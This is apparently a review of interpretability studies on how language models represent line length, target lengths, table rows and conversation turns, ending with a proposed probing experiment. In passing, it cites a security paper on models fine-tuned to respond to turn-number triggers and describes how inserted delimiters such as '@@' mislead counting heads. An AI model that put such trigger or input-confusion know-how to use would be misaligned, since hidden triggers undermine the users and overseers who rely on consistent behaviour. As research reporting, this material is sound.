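The output of a single boundary head does not determine how many characters remain. One head, for example, gives similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. The outputs of other heads, which have different offsets, change most between those two counts, and the sum of the heads' outputs identifies the number remaining.

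Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it would rank a random line break above a random non-break 91% of the time. Some errors occur because the model predicts the wrong next word.

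Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the model uses the lengths of earlier lines, which usually differ slightly. It may take the longest, average the recent ones or do something else.

### Causal tests and false delimiters

Gurnee and colleagues tested the count by ablating its subspace in one early layer and, for comparison, ablating a random subspace of the same size. Ablating the count's subspace substantially raised prediction error only where the next token was a newline.

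They also changed the count directly in the aluminum example. If $\mu_c$ is the average activation of tokens with count *c*, they replaced the activation *h* with

$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

for a range of values of *c*. They did this at the last two tokens in three neighbouring layers, adjusting the count at the earlier token to match. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar substitution worked for the number of characters remaining. This is strong causal evidence that the model uses the count, although the substitutions were all in one prompt.

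Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict what would fool the model. Some of the counting heads respond to the string `@@`, which marks the start of a section in the output of Git, a program that records changes to code, where it makes sense to start counting after the `@@`. When the researchers inserted `@@` into the aluminum example without changing the length of the lines, the heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly.

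Most strings disrupted the prediction much less. The model originally gave the newline a probability of 0.79, and the newline usually remained the top prediction when they inserted one of 180 two-character strings in the same places. The few strings that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code or delimiters, such as `>>`, `}}` and `||`. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower the newline's probability more.

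The effect also appeared when the model had to say which of two texts was shorter. It could choose a text containing `@@` even when that text was longer. But if the part after the `@@` was longer than the other text, the model chose the other text, as it would if it counted only from the `@@`. A head that counts turn delimiters could make a similar mistake when a user pastes in a transcript with its own speaker labels.

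Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the model with probes and patching alone and made little progress. They were looking for a number along one direction, had not separated line width from character count, and did not expect to find line width only at newlines. A probe that reads ordinary tokens could similarly miss a turn number that is represented only at turn delimiters.

### The same count in open models

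In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), Sinii and Balagansky repeated part of the study using open-weight models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted a newline in the right place, and trained linear probes to recover the number of characters since the last newline.

| Model | Newline accuracy | Best probe $R^2$ | Layer of best probe |
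|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3% to 19.7%, depending on size | 0.363 | 6 |

Most of the newer models learned to break lines, and the average activations again formed smooth curves. Three dimensions captured at least 93.9% of the variance in every model except GPT-2. Even the largest GPT-2 did far worse than Pythia-410m, so size alone does not explain the differences. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that training data matters more, especially how much formatted text it contains.

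The two Pythia models illustrate the difference between a probe decoding a quantity and the model using it. The probe worked slightly better on the smaller model, but the larger one predicted newlines far more often. The smaller model seems to have much of the information it needs without being able to use it to make the right prediction.

Sinii and Balagansky also looked at individual features in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. The 20 features that varied most with position had peaks spread over almost the whole line. They describe this as "a distributed bank of position-tuned features rather than a single scalar counter."

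Sinii and Balagansky used the same maximum width for every line, so the number of characters since the last newline almost determines the number left before the next one. The probes could have decoded either number, an ambiguity the original study avoided. This could also be one reason why the best layers came later than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which computes the remaining distance after the count. The stronger models' curves completed one rotation in about 155 characters, close to the line width, but with only one width the study could not test whether the period depends on it. It also included no interventions, so the replication covers the behaviour and the geometry but not the causal mechanism.

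### Countdown heads in Llama

The comparison at the centre of line breaking may also apply to other tasks. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model for sentences with a set length and final word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets below 11 words, the model almost always got the length exactly right. At 24 words, the median error was under four words.

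The researchers used patching to find where the model stores the target length. Suppose one prompt asks for an 8-word sentence and another for a 12-word sentence, both ending in the same word, and the model starts both sentences with the same seven words. The researchers cut off the 12-word sentence after the seventh word and replace the activations at one token of its request with those from the 8-word prompt. If that token carries the target length, the model should now favour the requested final word as the eighth word.

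The number itself was the most important token only in the first few layers. From about layer 4, patching "-word", the token right after the number, strongly raised the score of the final word. After layer 18, the same patch had almost no effect, so later tokens must have received the target length from "-word" by then.

Only three heads in layer 18 copied much from this token. Head 28's output was largest fairly early in the sentence, head 24's grew from the middle, and head 30's peaked at the end. Their combined output rose smoothly and peaked just before the sentence ended, whatever the target length. Dunefsky and colleagues named them countdown heads.

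The patching shows that the model uses the length stored at "-word". The evidence about the heads is weaker, because the researchers identified them from the size of their outputs and did not test whether switching them off disrupted the model's length tracking. They also rescaled all sentences to the same length in their measurements, which makes a head that tracks the number of words left look much like one that tracks the fraction of the sentence already written.

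### Lengths that nobody states

In many texts, a model has to infer the target length. Dunefsky and colleagues wrote prompts with two random strings of equal length, each between backticks, followed by a third. A model can use the length of the first two to predict where the third will end.

They tested whether the closing backticks carry this information. In prompts whose strings were 30, 40 or 50 characters long, they replaced the activations at the first two closing backticks with those from prompts whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, almost as accurately as it would with the shorter strings in the prompt. The text of the first two strings was unchanged, so the activations at the two backticks were enough to override it.

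Next, they compared these inferred lengths with stated ones. Llama shares each set of keys among eight heads, and the three countdown heads all use the same set. The researchers collected those keys from the closing backticks, from the closing delimiters of DNA sequences and from "-word". They then matched each length in one kind of prompt to the length in another kind with the most similar key. The matches lay close to a straight line, with an $r^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97. The slope acts as a conversion rate between units, such as words and characters.

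This suggests that the heads can read stated and inferred lengths in the same format. Patching a stated length into a prompt where the model has to infer the length would test this directly, but the researchers did not report doing so.

The comparison with current position also resembles the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For strings of 5 to 49 characters, the keys lay on one curve and the queries, which reflect the current position, lay on another. In heads 24 and 30, a query was most similar to the key for a string whose length was close to the current position. In head 28, the best match was a longer string, so this head responds earlier. Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that the mechanism generalizes across models. That is plausible, but the claim of a shared geometry rests on two models, and two of the three authors also worked on the Haiku study.

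### Tweets, tables and a poem

To find other uses of the heads, Dunefsky and colleagues built probes from the outputs of layer 18 at a given distance from the end of a sentence. They ran the probes on 10,000 samples of general text and 5,000 chat conversations, used Claude Opus 4.6 to label the passages with the strongest responses, and picked out interesting ones by hand. The probes responded near the ends of DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes, lists of coin tosses, padded cells in text tables, and tweets quoted in news articles.

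One passage especially relevant to turn number is a haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. The probe was active on most of the haiku's tokens. It responded most strongly to the newline after the second line and negatively to the one after the first. According to Dunefsky and colleagues, these responses reflect both the position within the line and the number of the current line in the poem.

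If so, the model distinguishes the first line from the second much as it would have to distinguish the first turn from the second. But the lines of a haiku have nearly fixed lengths, so the model could instead be tracking the total length so far. Testing poems with lines of very different lengths would separate the two explanations. The example also has only three lines, and the researchers selected it because it looked interesting.

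The researchers kept the chat conversations whole, so the probes could have responded as a conversation approached a limit on its number of turns. None of the examples they chose shows this. This is weak evidence against a turn countdown, because few conversations have a turn limit and the researchers were not looking for a countdown.

### How much of a reply the model has written

Models represent how much of a reply they have written, even though nothing in the text fixes where it has to end. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families to shorten sentences. They then trained a small nonlinear probe to predict each generated token's position in the output. On attention outputs from the second layer, the $R^2$ was usually 0.94 or more and often reached 0.99.

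A model could do this without a counter if an attention head measured the distance from the current token to the end of the prompt. RoPE makes that easy over a few dozen tokens.

Moon and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this signal. They took the individual units that best predicted the output position in Llama-2-13B and multiplied their values while the model wrote. When the prompt gave detailed length instructions, multiplying by positive numbers made the summaries shorter and multiplying by negative numbers made them longer. In one case, a factor of −10 lengthened a summary from 7 words to 19. One would expect this pattern if the model used these units to track how much it had already written. Changing units that did not predict position had little effect.

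In newer models where several heads share keys and values, as they do in the Llama model with the countdown heads, scaling the units controlled length only after Moon and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on the summarisation task.

The length already written seems to be available in earlier layers than the length the model will eventually write. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how to train models to follow length instructions, used probes to predict the total length of a reply. Probes worked even in shallow layers at the last token, when the reply was complete, but failed until about layer 10 at the first token.

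### How much of a reply is left

Predicting the end of a reply is harder. Merzouk and colleagues tested it on more than grade-school maths, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven datasets. Five datasets contained natural-language questions, and two contained instructions to count up or down.

A linear probe could estimate the length of a reply before the model wrote any of it. On the natural-language datasets, its error was between 0.57 and 0.88 times that of always guessing the median length. While the model was writing, a probe that read every token beat the median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. However, it beat a simple countdown from the initial estimate by more than one token in only 13 of the 20, roughly tied with it in two and did worse in five.

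The counting exercises give some evidence of where the estimate comes from, and the table shows the average error, in tokens, of probes trained on each one.

| Model | Always guessing the median | Probe, counting up to *n* | Probe, counting down from *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 118 | 34 | 4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 117 to 118 | 33 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 197 to 200 | 70 | 21 |

The probe's error is several times larger when a model counts up than when it counts down. This is probably because the latest number in a countdown is also the number of steps left, whereas when the model counts up, the probe has to combine the latest number with the target, which is far back in the prompt.

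Merzouk and colleagues built a simple predictor of the length of Llama's answers to grade-school maths problems, using only the question's length and the words in it. It lowered the prediction error from 58.7 tokens to 50.5, while the probe lowered it to 42.3, so surface features of the question account for about half of the probe's gain. Harder problems tend to have longer questions and longer answers, and a probe can use this correlation whether or not the length of the answer is already set inside the model.

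Another control used probes trained on shuffled labels. While the model was writing, their error was 66 to 68 tokens, barely better than the 70 tokens from guessing the median. The real probe's error was about 35 tokens, so it had learned something about each token's position in the reply, beyond the typical length of replies.

The results apply only to replies that finished within 1,024 tokens. On a dataset of long reasoning problems, this limit excluded 31% to 37.5% of Llama's replies. An accurate estimate of length would matter most for those longer replies.

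The jump of about 73 tokens at "Wait" was measured over 55 uses of the word by Qwen3-4B. At comparable tokens in other replies, the estimate fell by 0.7 tokens on average. All 55 uses came from the half of the replies on which the probe was least accurate. In one of them, the estimate read from the model's state rose from 71 to 277 when about 800 tokens remained, which was the right direction but still far too low.

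Merzouk and colleagues' steering results also depended on which layer they steered. They chose layer 24 after trying three. At layer 16, modest steering towards longer replies made 67% of replies reach the 1,024-token limit. They did not check whether the answers stayed correct under steering at layer 24, although the unsteered model still assigned the text fairly high probability.

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had earlier used small nonlinear probes to predict reply length and the number of reasoning steps from the prompt alone. (This is not the Dong group that studied positional vectors.) They call this planning, but when they asked the models to estimate the length of their own replies, the estimates were much less accurate than the probes' predictions. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" because a length can be predictable without the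 model having chosen it or using the prediction.

*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes to tell which tenth of a reasoning trace a token belonged to. The probes worked less well on longer traces. The paper acknowledges that they may have partly learned token position and the typical length of a trace.

### From place in a line to number of lines

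None of these experiments tested for turn number. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku restarts at each newline, so the closest equivalent in a conversation is position within a turn. A count of turns would instead have to increase at each turn delimiter.

Models also seem to represent some counts of larger units, such as the rows of a table. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues describe features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to particular rows or columns of Markdown tables. Probes for row and column numbers showed the same kind of curve as probes for character counts. A row number is much more like a turn number than a character count is, because it rises by one at each new row regardless of how much text the row contains.

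Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for row and column counts in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B, using generated tables with up to 15 rows and 9 columns. Linear probes identified the column at least 98% of the time and the row 75% to 82% of the time. Replacing three dimensions of the activations with those from a different row lowered the row probe's accuracy by 58 to 69 percentage points, while replacing three random dimensions lowered it by no more than one point.

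This shows that the row information is concentrated in a few dimensions. It does not show that the model uses that information, because Bassi and Tomar measured the probe's accuracy, not the model's behaviour. They also did not compare different rows at the same token position. Later rows come later in the text, so the probe could partly have been detecting token position. The same could happen with a turn-number probe trained on turns of equal length.

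Their results on nested brackets show another way to mistake a simple signal for a count. The average activations for depths 0 to 10 lay almost entirely along one direction, as one might expect of a depth scale. But in Gemma-2-2B, the activations for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and only depth 0 stood apart. The direction mostly encoded whether a token was inside any brackets. A probe for turn number could pick up a similar difference between the first turn and all the others, so it should also be tested on whether it can distinguish the 20th turn from the 30th.

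### How close these mechanisms come to a step counter

Like an explicit step counter, the line-breaking mechanism has a value that rises as the text goes on, and later parts of the network use that value to determine whether to break the line. A programmer might write the rule as "break the line when `count + next_word > width`".

Unlike a counter that adds to its old value, Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly estimates the length of the current line afresh at every token, from the newline and the tokens since then. The second layer uses the first layer's estimates to refine the count, not to carry a running total from token to token. If someone deleted the first half of a line, the model would presumably count only what was left, much like a program that recounts the delimiters in a transcript.

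Dunefsky and colleagues show that Llama can store a target length at one token and read it many tokens later. This is a form of memory, but the stored target doesn't change as the sentence progresses. The researchers did not trace how the model computes the current position, which it compares with the target. The probes for remaining length are weaker evidence of a step counter, because nobody has shown that the model normally uses the information they decode.

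Still, parts of these mechanisms could be useful for tracking turns. Closing delimiters can store information about the text before them, and attention heads can compare the current position with a stored target in several units. If a user asked for an interview with exactly ten questions, a model could in principle compare the number of questions so far with ten. The longest targets in Dunefsky and colleagues' main experiments were 24 words and about 50 characters, so a limit of ten or twenty turns would not be unusually large.

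A model probably learns to keep such a count only if its training rewards it. Wrapped text is common, and a model that miscounts the characters in a line will predict newlines in the wrong places. GPT-2's poor results suggest that models do not learn the count automatically. In most conversations, the next token depends very little on whether the current turn is the 20th or the 22nd, so training rewards a precise turn count much less. Games with a fixed number of guesses and interviews with a fixed number of questions are exceptions, so they would be good places to look for a turn counter.

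## What probes of conversations show

No published study appears to have tested whether a chat model's activations contain the turn number independently of token position and subject matter. Researchers have probed conversations for related properties, such as how far a dialogue has progressed or whether the user has given enough information to answer a question. Their results show several ways a probe could seem to detect turn number when it is detecting something else.

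### Early probes of dialogue position

The wording of a message can reveal roughly where it comes in a dialogue. In *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2020) encoded utterances from four dialogue collections with BERT, an early language model. BERT received at most two neighbouring utterances at a time, so it could not count all the earlier turns. The researchers then looked for directions in the encodings that separated early, middle and late utterances. These stages formed clear clusters in dialogues where the user had a goal, but overlapped much more in casual chat.

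This evidence comes from plots, and the method picks the directions that best separate the labels, so the clusters may look cleaner than they would on new dialogues. The label was also the fraction of the dialogue completed rather than the turn number, so the 4th utterance of 8 and the 20th of 40 have almost the same label.

Parthasarathi, Pineau and Chandar (2021), in *Do Encoder Representations of Generative Dialogue Models Encode Sufficient Information*, probed models that encoded the conversation so far. They divided each conversation into five consecutive blocks and trained a linear classifier to predict from the encoding which block the conversation had reached. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, for a transformer and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time.

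| Encoder | PersonaChat (casual chat), untrained | PersonaChat, trained | MultiWoZ (goal-oriented), untrained | MultiWoZ, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 53.0 | 40.7 | 51.2 | 32.0 |
| Two-way LSTM | 37.0 | 57.2 | 44.3 | 57.5 |

The probe worked better on the untrained transformer than on the trained one, even though the untrained one had random weights and could not have learned to follow a conversation. The researchers averaged the transformer's output over all tokens. If the model used the standard sinusoidal position vectors, the average of those vectors would depend on the length of the text, and the probe could have used this length information. The experiment did not control for length in tokens. Without the untrained model for comparison, a score of 41 out of 100 on a five-way choice might have looked like evidence that training had taught the transformer to track the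 conversation.

### Place within a round

The most direct study of turn structure so far is a small experiment on a 16-layer Llama model. The researcher had the model write both sides of 50 five-round conversations on varied topics and recorded its activations in layers 7 to 13. The researcher labeled each token with a phase, which rose from 0 to 0.5 over the user's turn, rose from 0.5 to 1 over the assistant's, and returned to 0 when the next round began.

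The experiment compared two ways a model's activations could represent phase, by moving along a line or around a circle. A linear probe predicted the phase φ itself, while a circular probe predicted sin(2πφ) and cos(2πφ). The two probes did about equally well. When the researcher shuffled the activations among the tokens, neither did better than always guessing the average.

The researcher also looked for a circle without a probe, using principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The researcher used Fourier analysis to find pairs of components that each completed one cycle per round, a quarter of a cycle apart. In layer 12, the best pair traced a noisy ellipse. The researcher concluded that the representation is probably a helix, which combines movement around a circle with movement along a line.

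The similar probe scores are weak evidence for a helix, because a line and a circle are hard to tell apart in these data. Most of the tokens were in assistant turns, which cover only half of the circle. Over that half, the cosine rises steadily from −1 to 1. If the phases are evenly spread, a straight line fits it with

$$R^2 = \frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 0.99$$

A linear representation would therefore let a probe predict the cosine almost perfectly in assistant turns. It would not help the probe predict the sine, which falls and then rises again, so scoring the sine and cosine separately would be more informative. The ellipse is better evidence for a circular component.

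This representation does not give the turn number, because the label restarts every round. In the two example conversations, the 1,770th token has nearly the same phase, about 0.77 in turn 4 of the 4-turn conversation and 0.70 in turn 36 of the 40-turn one. A helix could encode the number of rounds if each round made one loop and the next loop began higher up. The experiment did not test this, but a probe trained on the same recordings to tell the five rounds apart could.

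The evidence that the model represents phase is also limited. The test set was a random 20% of the tokens, not of the conversations, so the probe had usually trained on neighbouring tokens from the same reply. Comparing against shuffled activations rules out a chance result, but shuffling destroys every relationship between activations and tokens, so it cannot separate phase from the distance to the last delimiter or from the typical wording of openings and endings. The cycles might also reflect RoPE frequencies that happen to match the length of a round. The experiment used only one small model. It also did not intervene on the activations, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the phase.

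### When position explains the score

A probe for something unrelated to turn number can score well just because its label changes at a predictable point in the conversation. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, which studies whether a model's activations show that a user has not yet given enough information. In one of their conversations, the task is to work out how much money Maria raises by selling muffins. The user gives one fact per message: the number of trays, the number of muffins per tray, the price, and the quarter of the muffins she gives away. The label is "underspecified" until the user has supplied every necessary fact and "answerable" from then on.

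The benchmark has 423 conversations. Its turn index counts only the user's messages, so it corresponds to the round number. Kamiński and colleagues scored their probes by AUROC, also called AUC, which Gurnee and colleagues used for line breaks. Here it measures how often a probe ranks a random underspecified case above a random answerable one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

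The probes reached AUROCs of 0.925 to 0.935 across four models. The score −*t*/*T*, where *t* is the position of the current user message and *T* is the total number of user messages in the conversation, did just as well, with an AUROC of 0.934, though it is computed without the model or the text. It works because early messages are usually underspecified and final messages are usually answerable. Kamiński and colleagues had made 21% of the conversations answerable before the final message to weaken this pattern, but it remained strong enough for the score to match the probes.

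They then compared only messages with the same number, such as third messages with other third messages.

| Predictor | All messages | Same message number (2, 3 or 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.925 to 0.935 | 0.76 to 0.86 |
| Fraction of the conversation completed | 0.934 | 0.70 to 0.88 |
| Words in the user's messages | 0.91 | 0.79 |

Among messages with the same number, position as a fraction of the conversation's length still predicts the label because the conversations vary from three to five user messages. The third message can be the last in one conversation and the middle one in another. The model does not have access to the number of messages still to come, so it cannot calculate this fraction. It might infer the size of the task from the content, which Kamiński and colleagues consider consistent with their results. When they predicted the label from information available at the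 time, such as the message number, context length and type of task, the AUROC was 0.68.

The probe and the word-based classifier performed about equally well within a fixed message number, so the probe result doesn't show that the activations contain more information than the surface text. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored near chance, at 0.486 to 0.496, so this control didn't reveal that position could explain the result.

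Conversely, a turn-number probe trained on these conversations could do well by detecting how much of the task the user has described. It would then fail in a conversation where the user states the whole task at the start and asks for revisions over the next 30 turns.

One remedy is to measure what the activations add beyond position. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, did this with Qwen3-32B acting as a customer-service agent. The result of one of the agent's tool calls, such as a customer's ID, can supply an input for a later call. They trained a probe to predict which pairs of calls were linked in this way, and tested it each time on a complete session held out from training.

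Their position baseline, *B*, contained the two calls' places in the sequence, the distance between them, the total number of calls and the later call's place as a fraction of that total. They measured the probe's contribution as

$$\text{gain} = \text{AUROC}(h, B) - \text{AUROC}(B)$$

where *h* stands for the activations. Position alone scored 0.792. Adding the activations raised the score to 0.869, a gain of 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.032 to 0.127. Against a stronger baseline that also included the names of the tools, the gain fell to 0.041. Activations from an untrained copy of the model made predictions slightly worse than position alone.

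The probe also scored 0.869 when it had the activations without the position numbers. This could mean that the activations already contain the useful information about the order of the calls, or that the probe, which was strongly constrained to avoid overfitting, gave little weight to five extra numbers among more than 10,000.

Sun and Kazakov then replaced the activations at one call with those from another session. This changed the probe's output at a later, unaltered point, so the information, or something correlated with it, had passed along the sequence. But the agent still made the same tool call. A similar result for turn number would show that the information spreads through the conversation, but not that it affects the model's replies.

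### Counting events across a session

Position can also distort a probe meant to measure a count. *Whack a mole with a broken hammer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-1.5B read about 4,000 artificial sessions of an agent using a login system. Three failed logins locked the account, and logging out reset the count. The third failure produced the same error message as the first two, so the model had to count failures to tell that the account was locked.

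A linear probe identified which of six states the system was in with 88.6% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for a classifier that used only the text. When the order of events mattered, the probe was right 80.8% of the time, while no method that ignored order could exceed 60.4%. The activations therefore contained information about the order of events as well as which events had occurred.

The probe did much worse at separating two failures from three. When order mattered, it distinguished "two failures" from "locked" with only 50.8% accuracy, about chance. Stating the rules at the start of the session raised accuracy to 56%.

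Uneventful turns after the last failed login also changed what the probe read, although they did not change the number of failures.

| Uneventful turns since the last failed login | "Two failures" read correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82% |
| 2 to 4 | 34% |
| 5 to 8 | 10% |

In most of its errors, the probe predicted "locked". For accounts that were actually locked, accuracy rose from 59% just after the last failure to as high as 96% after more uneventful turns. The probe had probably learned to use elapsed time as a substitute for the number of failures. Another login attempt on a locked account breaks the rules and moves the session into a different state, so a session that stays locked must contain mostly uneventful turns. The probe could learn this pattern from the training data even if the model had not counted the failures.

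The post goes further and concludes that the model does not store the count at all. Its main evidence is a split-half test, in which two new probes trained on separate halves of the data agreed on only 34% of the cases that the original probe got wrong. This suggests that many of the errors were guesses by the probe rather than wrong counts in the model. However, guessing alone would not skew the errors so consistently towards "locked" as uneventful turns accumulate. The experiment also tested only one small model and used only linear probes, which can miss a count stored nonlinearly. Qwen3-8B's activations did contain a rough running count of scattered records.

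### Depth or subject matter

Some representations change a great deal as a conversation continues. The evidence suggests that these changes depend mostly on what the conversation is about and what role the model is playing, rather than on how many turns have passed. This limits their use as even a rough signal of turn number.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied how Gemma 3 27B represents whether an answer is true. They gave it yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and trained a linear classifier on the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". For a question *q* with a true answer $a^+$ and a false answer $a^-$, they summarised the result as

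$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \big[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\big]$$

where φ is the classifier's score for truth. A positive margin means that true answers score higher overall, and a negative one means that the classifier has them the wrong way round.

After the user announced "opposite day" and the conversation showed a few reversed answers, the margin reversed, and false answers scored higher than true ones. Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data so that the classifier would have to learn a direction that still separated true answers from false ones in these conversations.

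They then tested the improved classifier at successive points in two existing conversations. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. The model's own answers followed a similar pattern:

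| Type of question | Correct with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The general questions control for depth because they come after exactly the same number of turns and tokens as the questions about the topic. Yet the model's representation of their answers barely changes. Accuracy on identity questions fell most after the conversation in which the model had claimed to be a god, which also suggests that the changes depend on subject matter.

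The evidence is even clearer in a scripted argument where two copies of a language model debated whether they were conscious. The truth representation swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Turn number only goes up, so it cannot explain a shift that reverses with each change of speaker. In the chakras conversation, an extra round in which the model criticised its earlier replies also moved the margin for chakra questions much of the way back, though not above zero.

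Length in tokens doesn't seem to be enough to change the representations either. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed them, although its prompt asked for ten pages. A story about a language model becoming conscious changed them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did. Lampinen and colleagues think the difference is that the conversations cast the model in a role, while the stories were clearly fiction. Replaying a conversation written by another model had about the same effect as a live one, as expected if the text determines the activations.

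Conversation depth could still matter in combination with subject matter, since the reversals took a few rounds to develop. Lampinen and colleagues did not compare a few long turns with many short ones for the same role-play. They also used only a few conversations. Asking the model a question may itself change the role it is playing.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a similar dependence on subject matter in a different representation. They prompted three models to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average activations for each. They then defined an axis as

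$$a = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{characters}}$$

where the two terms are the average activations when the model behaves as its usual assistant and when it fully adopts a character. A model's position along this axis shows how close it is to its default persona. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over each turn to follow that position through a conversation.

Coding and other well-defined tasks kept the models near the default, while emotional disclosures and requests to reflect on their own nature moved them away from it. If the number of turns alone caused this drift, long coding sessions would produce it too.

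Changes of this kind could easily confound a turn-number probe. If the training data consisted mostly of emotional conversations, the probe might learn to use drift from the default persona as a proxy for turn number. It would then underestimate the turn number in the 40th turn of a coding session.

The meaning of a direction can also change during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras without any earlier conversation. After the chakras conversation, steering along the same direction made "no" more likely. On the consciousness questions, the effect stayed about the same. Kamiński and colleagues found a related failure when they applied probes trained on single questions to conversations. In three of their four models, the AUROC in the middle and late layers was between 0.20 and 0.55. A score well below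 0.5 means that the probe ranks most cases the wrong way round. A turn-number direction found in short conversations therefore needs testing in long ones before anyone uses it to steer a model.

### A test that would isolate turn number

*Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026), a computer security paper, comes closest to a controlled test. It found that a model fine-tuned to respond to turn number could distinguish the ninth turn from the eighth in both short and long conversations. A transformer can therefore learn to separate turn number from conversation length, but the test didn't establish whether ordinary chat models do so without special training, and it measured behaviour, not activations.

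A test of an ordinary model would begin with conversations in which turn number and length vary independently. For example, researchers could write conversations of 10, 20 and 40 turns at each of three lengths: 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. After training a probe on some of these conversations, they could fit its predictions $\hat k$ on the others with

$$\hat k = a + b\,k + c\,t$$

where *k* is the true turn number and *t* is the token position. A probe that reads turn number should have *b* close to 1 and *c* close to 0. If it reads only length, *b* will be close to 0.

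This grid still leaves a shortcut. If every turn in a conversation has the same length, the turn number is the token position divided by the turn length, and a model could estimate both of those without counting turns. Researchers can block this shortcut by pairing conversations with identical endings. Suppose two conversations of 2,000 tokens end with the same ten turns of 50 tokens each. The first 1,500 tokens consist of 6 turns of 250 tokens in one conversation and 30 turns of 50 tokens in the other. At the last token, the recent text, the position and the place within the turn are all identical, but one conversation is in its 16th turn and the other in its 40th.

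| What the probe reads | 16-turn conversation | 40-turn conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Turn number | 16 | 40 |
| Conversation length, assuming 50 tokens per turn | 40 | 40 |
| Conversation length divided by the length of the latest turn | 40 | 40 |
| Number of turns in the last 500 tokens | 10 | 10 |

The earlier parts of both versions should contain the same information, such as a list of facts split into a few long messages or many short ones. Delimiters also take up tokens, so the version with fewer turns needs slightly more text to reach the same token count.

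Topics should appear in random order, so that each is equally common at every turn number. Greetings, thanks and phrases such as "as I said earlier" should not cluster at particular points. The number of questions per turn should also vary. Otherwise, a model that tracks question marks would appear to count turns.

The test set should consist of whole conversations held out from training, rather than individual tokens. Some turn numbers, both within the training range and beyond it, should also appear only in the test set. A probe that works on unseen numbers within the range but fails beyond it may have learned only part of a curve, like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for character counts, so the failure would not prove that the model stops tracking the turn number. The probe should also distinguish nearby late turns, such as the 30th and 32nd.

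A probe for turn number would need to beat predictions from token position, from the words in the conversation and from an untrained copy of the model. Researchers should train separate probes on turn delimiters and on ordinary tokens, because a model may store the turn count only at delimiters. They should also record activations before and after a user asks how many turns there have been. If the turn number is decodable only after the question, the model probably counts turns only when asked.

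The paired conversations would also make patching results much easier to interpret. Both versions could end by asking for the number of messages so far. Researchers would then replace the activations of the ten shared turns in the 16-turn version with those from the 40-turn version. Because the tokens and positions match, the patch would carry over only the effects of the earlier turns. If the answer rose by about 24, the patched activations would have caused the change. A control patch from another 16-turn conversation should not change the answer.

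If the patch had no effect, the model might still be counting, because the tokens that produce the answer can attend directly to the earlier delimiters. Patching those final tokens as well would show whether the number appears only there. If the patch did work, a follow-up test could alter only the first of the ten shared delimiters. A rise of about 24 in the readings at the other nine would suggest that the model keeps a running count rather than recounting at each delimiter.

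## Behaviour in long conversations and counters written into the prompt

A model's behaviour can change over a long conversation even if nobody has found the turn number in its activations. The cause is hard to identify because the 15th turn differs from the 5th in token position, subject matter and the number of the model's own mistakes that come before it, as well as in turn number. Some systems also write a running count of tokens or steps into the prompt, so a model can seem to track the length of a conversation when it is only reading that count.

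### Repeated tool calls

The best behavioural evidence comes from *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025), which studied when models look something up a second time. In a typical case, the user asks about restaurant waiting times, the model calls a tool to find out, and the user later asks a question that the earlier result would answer if it were still current. Whether the model should reuse that result or call the tool again depends on how much time has passed, which it has little way to determine unless the messages carry timestamps.

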